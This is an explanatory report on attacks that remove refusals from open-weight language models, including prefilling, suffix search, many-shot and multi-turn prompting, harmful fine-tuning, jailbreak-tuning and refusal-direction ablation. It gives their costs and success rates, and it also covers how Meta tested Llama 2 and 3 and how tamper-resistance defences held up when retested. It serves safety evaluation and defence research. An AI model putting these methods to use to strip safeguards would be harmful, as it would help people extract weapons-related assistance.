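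Prefilling forces the model's answer to begin with agreement, whereas suffix search is only meant to make such an opening likely. In the 2026 study by Struppek and colleagues, prefilling worked against nearly all the large recent models. The study covered models from six developers, including the Llama 3 family (from 2024), Llama 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. Its main set of requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

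A Gemma 3 model wrote most of the openings after someone had removed its refusals by ablation, another attack on open weights.

Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. The wording of the prefill mattered far more than size. Across six large models, a general expression of agreement succeeded on average 20% of the time, agreement that named the request 47%, and the best strategy 74%. A developer who tested only the simplest prefill would have greatly underestimated how often the attack could succeed.

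Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, which complicates the attack. When the researchers prefilled the reasoning, most of these models produced harmful instructions in it but then often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is reasonable because the person running the model can read both parts.

The larger gpt-oss model was more resistant. Prefilling its reasoning worked on only 25% of requests, even when a request counted as a success if any strategy worked. Bypassing the reasoning stage raised this to at least 99%. But it also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics questions, from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy.

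The researchers then wrote a prefill that imitated gpt-oss's safety reasoning. It succeeded on 92% of requests and lowered accuracy in mathematics by less than 5 points. They did not tune it extensively, so a more determined attacker might do better.

Prefilling can also match ablation. An ablated version of the larger gpt-oss model answered 98% of the harmful requests. When another AI model compared successful answers for clarity, completeness and depth, it chose the prefilled gpt-oss model's answer in 87% of pairs. For two Qwen3-Next models, it chose the ablated version's answer in 86% and 92% of pairs. The better attack depends on the model, and someone with the weights can try both.

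The study's requests were fairly general and required little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The results show that the models stopped refusing, but they are weaker evidence of how much the models could help with a difficult technical task.

### Which methods reach products?

The methods differ in what an attacker needs to prepare them and to use them on a product:

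| Method | Needed to prepare it | Needed to use it on a product |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompting | Examples of harmful answers | A product that accepts very long prompts |
| Few examples chosen by search | Token probabilities, easily read from a local copy | A prompt that keeps the special formatting |
| Suffix search | Weights of the same or a similar model | A prompt |
| Prefilling | A suitable opening | Control over the start of the reply |
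| Extending the window | The weights | Control of the product's own copy |

The risk from prefilling comes mainly from people who run the model themselves, but Struppek and colleagues note that several companies' APIs also let customers write the start of a reply. A shopper using a customer-service assistant would not normally have that access.

Anil and colleagues point out that many-shot prompting also works less directly through an ordinary chat page, because the standard version requires invented earlier turns, which services such as ChatGPT do not let users insert. But they found that changing the labels on the turns did not make the attack less effective, so blocking the usual labels would not be a reliable defence.

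Some attacks require only conversation with the model. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models this way in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a report from the technology company Cisco. Single messages succeeded 13% of the time on average, while conversations that approached the harmful request over several messages succeeded 64% of the time. The rate rose from 17% to 87% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 6% to 40% for the smaller gpt-oss model.

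Cisco sells protection against such attacks. The comparison also overstates how much the gradual approach itself contributes, because a conversation gives the attacker more chances than a single message. The rates still matter for businesses, because any customer who can chat with a product can be this persistent.

A business can add warnings to the prompt as a defence. Anil and colleagues placed them before and after the user's text, which cut the success rate of a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead only cut it to 54%. The researchers had not yet tested how much the warnings would reduce the model's usefulness.

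## How have fine-tuning attacks changed since the early open models?

In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2, several groups of researchers showed that a short round of fine-tuning could make an open-weight model stop refusing harmful requests. Later methods need less computing time or fewer examples, or do less damage to the model's other abilities, but they still work by retraining the weights.

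### Why so little training is enough

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe fine-tuning as a search for a change Δ to the weights θ that minimises

L = −Σ log P(answer | request; θ + Δ)

The sum covers every example in the training set, so training makes the example answers more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives an agreeing first word a probability of 1% but, once it has agreed, gives each later word of a harmful answer 90%. The first word then adds 4.6 to L and each later word only 0.1, so training pushes much harder on the first word than on any other. The first word also pushes the model towards agreement in every training example, while the later words vary, which probably helps the change carry over to requests outside those examples.

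The success of prefilling supports this picture, because a few agreeing words are enough to draw out knowledge that refusal training left in place.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used only 100 examples to undo safety training that had used about 100,000. They cite an earlier finding that 1,000 examples can teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. The assumption is that the model already has the knowledge and the examples only trigger its use. Refusal training may be just as easy to overwrite for the same reason.

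### Removing refusal and adding a skill

Removing a model's refusals adds no new abilities, so to teach it a harmful skill, an attacker would need accurate material on the subject and enough expertise to recognise a good answer.

In early fine-tuning experiments by Yang and colleagues, another language model wrote the example answers, which averaged fewer than 200 words. The researchers then tested the retrained models on illegal activity, hate speech and malware. They had left all three subjects out of the training examples, so the examples can't have taught the models much about them.

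*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) tested a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on HarmBench, which grades most requests by whether the model attempts the harmful task. Fine-tuning raised the model's compliance with requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs from 4% to 96%. But HarmBench grades copyright requests by whether the model correctly reproduces the protected text, and on these the success rate fell from 27% to 17%. Fine-tuning made the model refuse less often, but it did not teach the model texts it hadn't memorized.

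In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) saw a similar limit when they retrained an image generator. Training it on sexual requests raised the share of harmful images for such requests from 56% to nearly 90%. The increase for violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that the generator may never have learned some of these concepts, so retraining would have to teach it those concepts as well as remove its safeguards. They did not test this explanation.

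The danger of removing refusals grows with the model's abilities. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that larger Llama 3 models show more dangerous capability once their safeguards are removed. None of these studies measured the cost of teaching a model a harmful skill it lacked. Recovering knowledge that a developer has removed is a separate problem.

### Llama 2 in 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 to 100 harmful examples, then tested the fine-tuned models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. According to a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), ten examples were enough to make both models respond to most harmful prompts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cost less than $0.20.

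Another ten examples, none openly harmful, trained the models to put obedience first. They also made both models willing to follow almost any harmful instruction. A hosted service that screened customers' training data for harmful content could easily have missed them.

Yang and colleagues attacked eight models from five organisations, including the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, using 100 examples and no more than one GPU-hour (one chip running for an hour). The examples were single questions in English, but the retrained models also gave harmful answers in longer conversations and in languages such as French and Chinese.

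These attacks used fairly small models. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, extended the attack to the largest Llama 2 with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition to it. For an input x, the output becomes

Wx + BAx

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. B could have 1,000 rows and 10 columns, and A could have 10 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes only 20,000 numbers to train.

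The retraining cost less than $200 and needed only one GPU. The original 70B model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the retrained model refused 0.6%. A human annotator also read the retrained model's answers, in case automatic phrase matching had missed some refusals. The model's MMLU score rose from 62% to 63%, so the training did not appear to damage its general knowledge.

Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple prompt attack on the original Llama 2 models, which still refused 35% to 55% of requests in another test. Fine-tuning reduced refusals much more, although the researchers did not systematically measure whether the answers were correct or useful.

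### How much did the cost fall?

Volkov, of Palisade Research, writes that the computing needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from Volkov's own tests, in which standard fine-tuning methods took five minutes and less than $0.50 for Llama 3 8B, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for Llama 3 70B. Newer methods cut the time to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model. The 8B model could also be retrained for free in half an hour on a public cloud service.

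The trend is less dramatic than it looks, because the 2022 figure is an estimate for a different task. Volkov started from Alpaca, a 2023 project that took 24 GPU-hours to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. Scaling this up to 65 billion parameters gives about 223 GPU-hours (65/7 × 24). Volkov also matched the models by exam score rather than size. The 2022 estimate is for a model about eight times as large as Llama 3 8B, so part of the fall is due to small models getting better.

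Comparing models of the same size is fairer. Lermen and colleagues spent up to $200 on the 70B version of Llama 2, and Volkov spent less than $2.50 on the 70B version of Llama 3. These figures still aren't fully comparable, because the $200 included generating the training examples, while Volkov reused examples from the earlier projects and counted only computing time.

The time and money needed to attack the same model also varied widely within 2023. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from Llama 2 13B for less than $200. Volkov reports that this took tens of hours and used about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs. In the same month, Yang and colleagues retrained the same model with 100 examples in an hour or less. The two groups used different tests, so the larger training set may have removed refusals more completely. Still, much of the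 apparent saving after 2023 was already possible that year with less data.

Some of the fall came from real technical improvements. Storing the weights at lower precision let large models fit on one GPU, and Volkov credits better GPU software with making training about eight times faster. The smaller training addition also made the attack easier to share. One person can train it and distribute a file of less than 100 megabytes, which others can add to their own copies of Llama 3 to remove its guardrails immediately.

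Volkov describes the loss of ability as minimal, and most of the exam scores support this, though the mathematics scores do not. On a shortened version of GSM8K, standard fine-tuning lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 76% to 68%, and refusal-direction ablation lowered it to 71%. For the 70B model, fine-tuning lowered the score from 92% to 87%, while ablation left it at 92%. These estimates come from a small sample of questions, but they suggest that fine-tuning was not clearly better than ablation on the same models.

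### Combining a prompt attack with training

Once removing refusals cost only a few dollars, researchers had little reason to lower the price further. They began to look for attacks that worked with fewer harmful examples or evaded the checks on hosted fine-tuning services. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) added the text of a prompt attack to the harmful training examples, then included the same text in their requests to the retrained model. Some of the same researchers had shown in 2024 that this method worked on GPT-4o.

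Their main tests were on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each test used 100 harmful examples, usually hidden among thousands of harmless ones so that the services' automatic checks would not reject the data. A training run cost about $50 on average. The researchers graded the answers with StrongREJECT, which scores each one from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and more specific and convincing answers score higher.

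The best version of the attack scored close to the maximum on nearly every model. The added text did not always have to be a prompt attack. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning gave GPT-4o a score of about 0.35, and adding a harmless instruction about writing style at least doubled it. The researchers don't know why this works, and the effect was inconsistent on the smaller open-weight models.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B took an average of 15 minutes. Volkov took five minutes on the similar Llama 3 8B, but with different hardware and a different amount of data. Murphy and colleagues found that as few as ten harmful examples could remove almost all refusals. Jailbreak-tuning worked better than ordinary harmful training when data or training time was limited, but with enough of both, the two methods reached about the same level of harmfulness.

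The main advantage of jailbreak-tuning matters less to someone who holds the weights, because nobody checks their training data and they can easily add a few more examples or minutes of training. But a business could also unknowingly download a modified model that misbehaves only when a request contains certain words, because ordinary testing might not reveal the change.

Jailbreak-tuning largely preserved general knowledge in three of the four OpenAI models that the researchers tested on MMLU, but GPT-4.1 mini lost some. They did not run this test on the two open-weight models. StrongREJECT also doesn't measure whether a detailed answer is correct.

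Murphy and colleagues found that prompt attacks which worked better on unmodified models also tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning. They had few strong prompt attacks to compare, so this evidence is limited. If the pattern holds, a new prompt attack could also lead to a better fine-tuning attack on older models.

### One request and no example answers

GRP-Obliteration, which Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026, uses reinforcement learning and needs no example answers. The model being attacked writes several answers to a harmful request, a second AI model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The attacker needs to supply only the request and the scoring model.

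Microsoft (2026) tested the attack on 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-20b. One version used a set of harmful requests, and another used a single request for a fake news article. Microsoft notes that this request was fairly mild and did not mention violence, crime or explicit content, but training gpt-oss-20b on it raised the model's compliance from 13% to 93% on a test covering 44 categories of harm.

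The results for Llama 3.1 8B allow a comparison of several methods on the same model. The StrongREJECT scores here are out of 100 and come from a different grader than the one Murphy and colleagues used:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench success | StrongREJECT score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 2.2 | 68.3% | 84.4% |
| Refusal-direction ablation | 70% | 35.8 | 67.9% | 83.2% |
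| TwinBreak (pruning) | 93% | 39.5 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| GRP-Obliteration, many requests | 92% | 65.0 | 68.4% | 83.4% |
| GRP-Obliteration, one request | 93% | 72.4 | 68.3% | 81.3% |

On this model, training on a single request removed refusals more thoroughly than ablation did, with little loss of ability. Pruning removed them about as often but severely damaged the model's ability to do mathematics.

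Results differed on other models. On Qwen3-14B, training on one request lowered the GSM8K score from 92.1% to 70.6%, while the ablated version scored 92.7%. The ablated version also scored higher on StrongREJECT, at 75.4 against 63.7.

Russinovich and colleagues report that even the one-request version outperformed ablation on average across all 15 models. But the ablated models they tested were ones other people had posted online, and some were badly damaged. One ablated Ministral model scored 24.5% on MMLU, about what random guessing would achieve on four-choice questions. It still had a HarmBench success rate of 90%, although its StrongREJECT score was only 0.8.

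Leaving out the four Ministral models removes most of the difference. Across the other 11, HarmBench success rates averaged 90% for training on one request and 88% for ablation, and StrongREJECT scores averaged 59 and 58. GRP-Obliteration was much better on some models and worse on others, so it gives attackers another option rather than a consistently better method.

The attacker has to collect less data, but the researchers reported neither training time nor cost, so it isn't clear whether the attack is cheaper than earlier ones. Reinforcement learning can require more computing than ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to generate and score many answers.

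The training also seemed to change how a model judged requests. Gemma 3 12B's average harmfulness rating for 100 requests fell from 7.97 to 5.96 on a scale from 0 to 9, with lower ratings for 93 of them. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions associated with refusal rotated by an average of 29 degrees. Retraining may therefore do more than remove the direction that ablation targets. This could help explain why defences against ablation gave little protection against harmful fine-tuning in the small test by *INSEP*.

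### Better variants of a known class

All these methods belong to the same attack class because each retrains the weights to make the model stop refusing. LoRA made large models easier to attack, and jailbreak-tuning made small numbers of harmful examples more effective. Qi and colleagues had already succeeded with ten examples in 2023, and the smallest number needed hardly changed by 2025.

GRP-Obliteration is the strongest candidate for a new kind of attack, but it is better described as a variant of earlier ones. It still changes the weights, and researchers had already used reinforcement learning to corrupt models' safety training by 2024. It may need its own test, however, because it supplies no harmful example answers and so might defeat a defence that stops a model from learning from them. This could matter for tamper-resistant training, which tries to make safeguards survive later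 changes to the weights.

The later variants add little to the danger from Llama 2. Lermen and colleagues had already cut the 70B model's refusal rate to below 1% in 2023, so a newer method could mainly save money or preserve slightly more of the model's ability. The later variants matter more for models trained to withstand the earlier attacks.

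## Could these attacks have been foreseen at release?

Suffix search, fine-tuning, many-shot prompting and refusal-direction ablation all built on earlier research, some of it years old when Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Whether anyone could have foreseen the attacks depends on what researchers had published by then and whether that work seemed important before the attacks succeeded.

### Precursors and dates

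Suffix search has a clear precedent. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used models' weights to search for short token strings that would push a model towards a chosen output when added to almost any text. One string cut accuracy on a type of logic question from about 90% to below 1%. Others made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce racist text. The strings also worked on models not used in the search. The 2023 attack had the same main features, except that it also had to overcome refusal training, which GPT-2 lacked.

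Since the 1980s, researchers have studied "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when trained on something new. This suggested that fine-tuning could wear away a model's refusals. But it also suggested that fine-tuning might damage the model's other abilities, which would have made it a poor attack.

Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, came much closer. They warned that anyone could download an open model and adapt it to a harmful task, and they measured how much the released weights would help:

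advantage = M(best adaptation of the released model) − M(best adaptation of a random model)

M is performance on the harmful task, and both adaptations use the same small set of examples. "Best" means the attacker can try many training procedures and keep the one that works. The researchers wanted to train models for which this advantage was zero or less, so that an attacker might as well start from scratch. The harms they described came from teaching a model a new task, such as identifying dissidents, rather than from removing refusals, which few open models had in 2022.

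Many-shot prompting extends in-context learning, which OpenAI demonstrated at scale with GPT-3 in 2020. By the end of 2023, researchers had tried to overcome refusals by putting a few examples in the prompt.

Ablation borrows from concept erasure, and removes refusal in much the same way that earlier work removed other concepts. In April 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues published a way to remove information such as gender from a model's internal representations by repeated projection. Belrose and colleagues (2023) applied erasure at every layer of a language model to remove information about parts of speech and, separately, gender bias.

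| Attack | Earliest clear precursor | First demonstration on a chat model | Affected model and its release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | Universal triggers, August 2019 | July 2023 | Llama 2 7B, July 2023 | Under a month |
| Fine-tuning | Self-destructing models, November 2022 | October 2023 | Llama 2 7B and 13B, July 2023 | 3 months |
| Many-shot prompting | In-context learning, 2020; few-example attacks, 2023 | First half of 2024 | Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 6 to 11 months |
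| Refusal-direction ablation | Concept erasure, April 2020 | April 2024 | Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, July 2023 | 9 months |

Arditi and colleagues posted a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on an online forum in April 2024. Their full paper followed in June.

### What Meta reported testing

Meta's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), describes how more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tested the models entirely through prompts. They tried role-play, false premises, misspellings, metaphors, languages other than English and long conversations. Meta also tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and described the findings as marginal.

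Meta measured robustness by counting how many prompts per person per hour led to a response that broke its rules. For the 7B model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining, so a tester needed about 33 minutes to find a successful prompt at the start and about 2 hours and 13 minutes at the end. This is a real improvement against people who write prompts by hand, but it is little evidence of robustness to an automated search, which uses computing time instead, or to retraining that makes the model comply with plain requests.

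*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta reported no tampering attacks in its testing of Llama 2 or Llama 3, though it may have run some. One could defend this for Llama 2 on the grounds that nobody had yet published such an attack on a chat model's refusals, but not for the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024. By then, fine-tuning attacks on Llama 2 had been public for nine months, and ablation for about three.

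Meta said its red team, the group that attacks a model to test it, focused on prompts because these were closer to likely real-world use. It did keep up with new research on prompts. After Anil and colleagues published many-shot prompting, Meta trained its models on conversations in which the assistant behaves safely despite unsafe examples earlier in the prompt. It then tested the models with up to 256 examples and reported that the training had effectively neutralised the attack. Meta tested for attacks by users typing into a product but reported no test for an attacker who had the weights, so its choice of tests seems to have depended more on whom it expected to attack the model than on what researchers had published.

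Meta's testers also found that gradually escalating conversations could lead a model into very harmful answers, and the company expected this to become more common as models handled longer contexts. In Cisco's 2025 tests, multi-message attacks succeeded 87% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that Meta was right about the danger but had not removed it from a later model.

### The case for foresight

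A developer that publishes a model's weights knows that recipients will be able to change the prompt, the start of the reply, the activations and the weights. It can use these points of access to list classes of attack without inventing the algorithms that would carry them out.

The argument that these attacks were foreseeable is strongest for fine-tuning, because Meta expected people to retrain Llama 2. In the model card, Meta lists adapting the pretrained models as an intended use and asks developers to do their own safety tuning. Meta also released those pretrained models without the safety training it gave the chat versions, and warned that they needed further safeguards before use. It would have been easy to ask what would happen if someone retrained a chat model to make it less safe.

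Meta could have tested whether fine-tuning would remove Llama 2's refusals before releasing it, because the experiment takes little compute. Yang and colleagues later removed the 13B model's refusals with 100 examples and no more than one GPU-hour. Meta had used 3.3 million GPU-hours to pretrain the Llama 2 family.

For suffix search, there is a forecast from before the attack, which is better evidence of foreseeability than a precursor. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested existing automated text attacks on Vicuna, an open chat model. ARCA, which had made GPT-2 produce toxic text up to 84% of the time, succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, and GBDA succeeded about 1% of the time.

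These low success rates reflected weak attacks and could not show that safety training had made the model robust. The researchers tested the attacks on cases where they knew from brute-force search that a successful string existed, and the attacks still failed to find it. A decade of research on image classifiers had also shown that an attacker can nearly always find an input that makes a neural network misbehave. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would make chat models misbehave too.

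Zou and colleagues published such an attack the next month. Two of the forecasters, Carlini and Nasr, worked on it, so they helped fulfil their own forecast. The forecast was still correct about the kind of attack, although it gave no date, method or success rate.

Nina Rimsky also proposed attacking the activations soon after Llama 2 came out. In *Red-teaming language models via activation engineering* (2023), Rimsky subtracted a "refusal" vector from the activations of the 7B chat model. The altered model gave opinions and described stereotypes, which it normally refused to do. Rimsky suggested testing models this way because if a small internal change can trigger unwanted behaviour, a prompt might too. One reader commented that the result seemed like strong evidence that vectors for bypassing refusals existed.

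### The case against hindsight

The table above includes only attacks that worked, and people can find a precursor to almost any successful attack in hindsight. A fairer test is to assess how those precursors looked before the attacks were invented, alongside others that never led to a working attack.

In the spring of 2023, a tester who wanted to search for harmful prompts automatically could choose from at least four published methods: AutoPrompt, ARCA, GBDA and PEZ. Zou and colleagues later compared three of them with their own attack by trying to make Vicuna produce exact target strings. GBDA and PEZ never succeeded, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time, and the new attack 88%. All the new attack's components had existed before in similar forms. A tester could have foreseen that someone might improve one of these methods, but it would have been hard to know which one, or that a small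 change to AutoPrompt would make such a difference.

The evidence about ablation was even more misleading, because it might have made people who followed the work closely less worried about attacks on activations. In October 2023 a group that included Zou found directions for harmfulness in Vicuna 13B but used them to make the model refuse more often, and reported no results on bypassing refusals. In December Rimsky and colleagues found that steering changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about refusal but did not bypass refusals when the model wrote freely. Four months later, Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a direction at every layer bypassed refusals in models from several developers.

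The researchers had not set out to build an attack. According to the preview, they first tried to trace the individual components responsible for refusal, learned little, and then looked for directions instead. They added the section on related work after readers asked which parts of the method were new. The connection between concept erasure and ablation now seems obvious partly because the researchers pointed it out themselves, after the attack had succeeded.

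The starting date of that line of work also depends on what counts as a precursor. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted a gender direction from word representations in 2016. Counting their work would make the precursor seven years older than Llama 2, and the attack would look long overdue. If a precursor has to involve refusal in a chat model, the earliest clear one is Rimsky's post, which came after Llama 2's release, so the attack looks impossible to foresee.

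Meta's researchers noted in their July 2023 report that Llama 2 learned to give safe answers quickly, and they stopped collecting written demonstrations after a few thousand. In hindsight, this suggests that refusal is a shallow change that an attacker could reverse just as quickly. At the time, it would have been natural to take it as good news about how easily models learn to be safe.

Nobody could have been expected to predict ablation's method, its cost of under $5 or its success rate. The result, a model that no longer refused, was easier to anticipate. Arditi and colleagues did not think their method substantially changed the risk of publishing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals. A developer that had fine-tuned its own model as an attacker would have known this before release, but not that an attacker could remove refusals without training or harmful example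 answers.

Testers can also foresee an attack class without knowing how to interpret a failed attempt. Another reader of Rimsky's post asked how safe to consider a model that keeps refusing when someone adds a steering vector of a given strength. The post gave no way to convert that strength into the effort an attacker would need, and the failed steering experiments that December turned out to be a poor guide to ablation.

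### How new was each attack?

An attack can be new because nobody has described its class, because it is a new variant of a known class, or only because the developer did not test it. For every attack except fine-tuning, the answer changed within a year:

| Attack | For Llama 2 (July 2023) | For Llama 3.1 (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | New variant | Known; no test described |
| Fine-tuning | Known threat; no test reported | Known; no test reported |
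| Many-shot prompting | New variant | Known and tested |
| Refusal-direction ablation | New class | Known; no test reported |

Fine-tuning is the most debatable entry for Llama 2. Mitchell and colleagues had already described harmful retraining in general, but the studies that used it to remove Llama 2's refusals came three months after the release. It belongs with the untested attacks because those studies used a standard training method and changed only the examples, though one could call it a new variant because of their timing.

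Many-shot prompting was a new variant, and testers could hardly have tried it at full length on Llama 2 because the model's context window was short.

Of the four attacks, only ablation counts as a new class for Llama 2. Researchers had erased concepts from models before, but not to stop a chat model from refusing. By the time Meta published its Llama 3 report, a preview of the method had been online for almost three months, and anyone could have tried it for a few dollars. Fine-tuning attacks were also already public and inexpensive to try. Meta therefore needed diligence rather than foresight to run the tampering tests that were missing for Llama 3.1.

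Meta may have lacked a convenient set of tests to run. *TamperBench*, which its developers call the first unified toolkit for tampering attacks and evaluations, appeared in February 2026, more than two years after the first fine-tuning attacks on Llama 2. It includes ordinary harmful fine-tuning, jailbreak-tuning and attacks in several languages, and it measures how harmful a model becomes and how much ability it keeps.

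## What does passing a pre-release attack test prove?

One successful attack proves that a model has a weakness. Meta would almost certainly have found one in Llama 3.1 if it had tried to fine-tune the refusals out before release. A failed attack proves much less, because the safeguard may be strong or the attack may have been weak. When Carlini and colleagues tested the text attacks of early 2023, for example, the attacks missed harmful strings that the researchers already knew existed.

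### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester picks 300 harmful requests at random from a large collection, tries the same attack once on each, and gets no harmful answers. If the attack's true success rate on such requests is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^300

That chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a success. The limit depends on how many attempts the tester makes:

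| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% attack success rate can still be enough for an attacker who repeats a request hundreds of times, but only if every try has the same 1% chance of working. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, repeating a request gains nothing. A test that tries each request once can't distinguish these two cases.

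The calculation also covers only one attack, on requests like those in the collection, as judged by one grader. It doesn't show whether the model resists other attacks. Llama 2 7B, for example, resisted handwritten prompts fairly well but not suffix search.

The attempts also have to be independent, which is harder to arrange for tampering attacks than for prompts. A tester who fine-tunes a model once and then asks it 300 questions has made only one attempt at fine-tuning. If that training run went badly, all 300 answers may be harmless for that reason, while an attacker needs only one run that goes well. The tester has ruled out only success rates above 95%.

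### Training a model to withstand tampering

Fine-tuning removes ordinary refusal training so easily that a model with only this protection will predictably fail a test that uses a fine-tuning attack. The tests are more informative for models with tamper-resistant training. Developers of tamper-resistant methods have reported that many attacks failed, and other researchers have since checked some of their results.

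Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate the attacker during training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), first scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much hazardous ability the copy has regained, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. After many rounds of this, the method should arrive at weights θ that minimise

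a · E[L_attack(attack(θ))] + b · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_attack is low when the attacked copy is still safe, L_retain is low when the original model keeps its ordinary abilities, and a and b set the balance between these aims. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the outcome of a whole training run may not be feasible, so TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

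Without any defense, Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% on multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Guessing would score 25%. The version trained with TAR averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, compared with 61.3% for the best of the other defenses. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated exam subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

TAR did less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered.

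RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model until its representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer. The aim is to leave no harmful information for an attacker to recover. They reported that a Llama-2-7B model trained this way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but noted that fine-tuning in larger steps could break the defence.

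SEAM, from Wang and colleagues in 2025, tries to make harmful training damage the model. A gradient gives the direction in which a model's loss, or error, rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. A small training step of size η on harmful examples changes the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the harmless loss by about

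−η(g_b·g_h)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses, g_h and g_b, point in opposing directions. Their dot product is then negative, so a training step that lowers the harmful loss raises the harmless loss. If g_h is (1, 0), g_b is (−0.8, 0.6) and the learning rate η is 0.1, the dot product is −0.8 and the harmless loss rises by about 0.08. An attacker who keeps training should end up with a model that does everything badly. This defense works only against attacks that train the model, because other attacks don't take these steps.

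### The same tests, run again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two defences, TAR and RepNoise, on the models that the defences' developers had published. They mostly used fine-tuning attacks of the kind those developers said the defences could resist.

For RepNoise, they first ran each attack from the original evaluation five times, using the same code, data and grader and changing only the order of the training examples. The original code had kept that order fixed, so repeating the test would always have given the same result. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B.

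TAR had the same problem. Its developers reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that a third raised the score on the biology questions only to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were real, but the attacks' results varied widely from run to run.

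Other small changes also helped the attacker. Attacks on both defences were more consistent with widely used training software than with the developers' own. An early TAR model scored about 25% when graded only on the answer letter it gave the highest probability. It scored above 45% when the questions used its usual chat format and people or GPT-4o graded the whole reply. An updated TAR model fixed this weakness but became too cautious about harmless biology.

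The researchers found a better attack by looking at how training went wrong in the failed ones. The gradients were very large in the first few steps, and the resulting weight changes probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. The attack became much more reliable when training started more gently. Tamirisa and colleagues had run into a similar problem while developing TAR. One version of their training objective disrupted only the attacker's first steps, so they replaced it, but the retest suggests that the final method still depended partly on early disruption.

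The retest also casts doubt on whether either defence removed the knowledge it targeted. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained most of its score on the biology questions after training on material its developers had chosen as safe to keep. This training should not have retaught the hazardous material, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

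Averages can hide this kind of failure. The first version of the TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks on the biology safeguard, 20 of which were variations of the same fine-tuning approach on the same data. Only two used LoRA, and both got past the defence. If 26 attacks failed completely and two succeeded completely, the average success rate would be 7%, but an attacker who knew which two worked would succeed every time. Qi and colleagues therefore argue that developers should emphasise the worst result.

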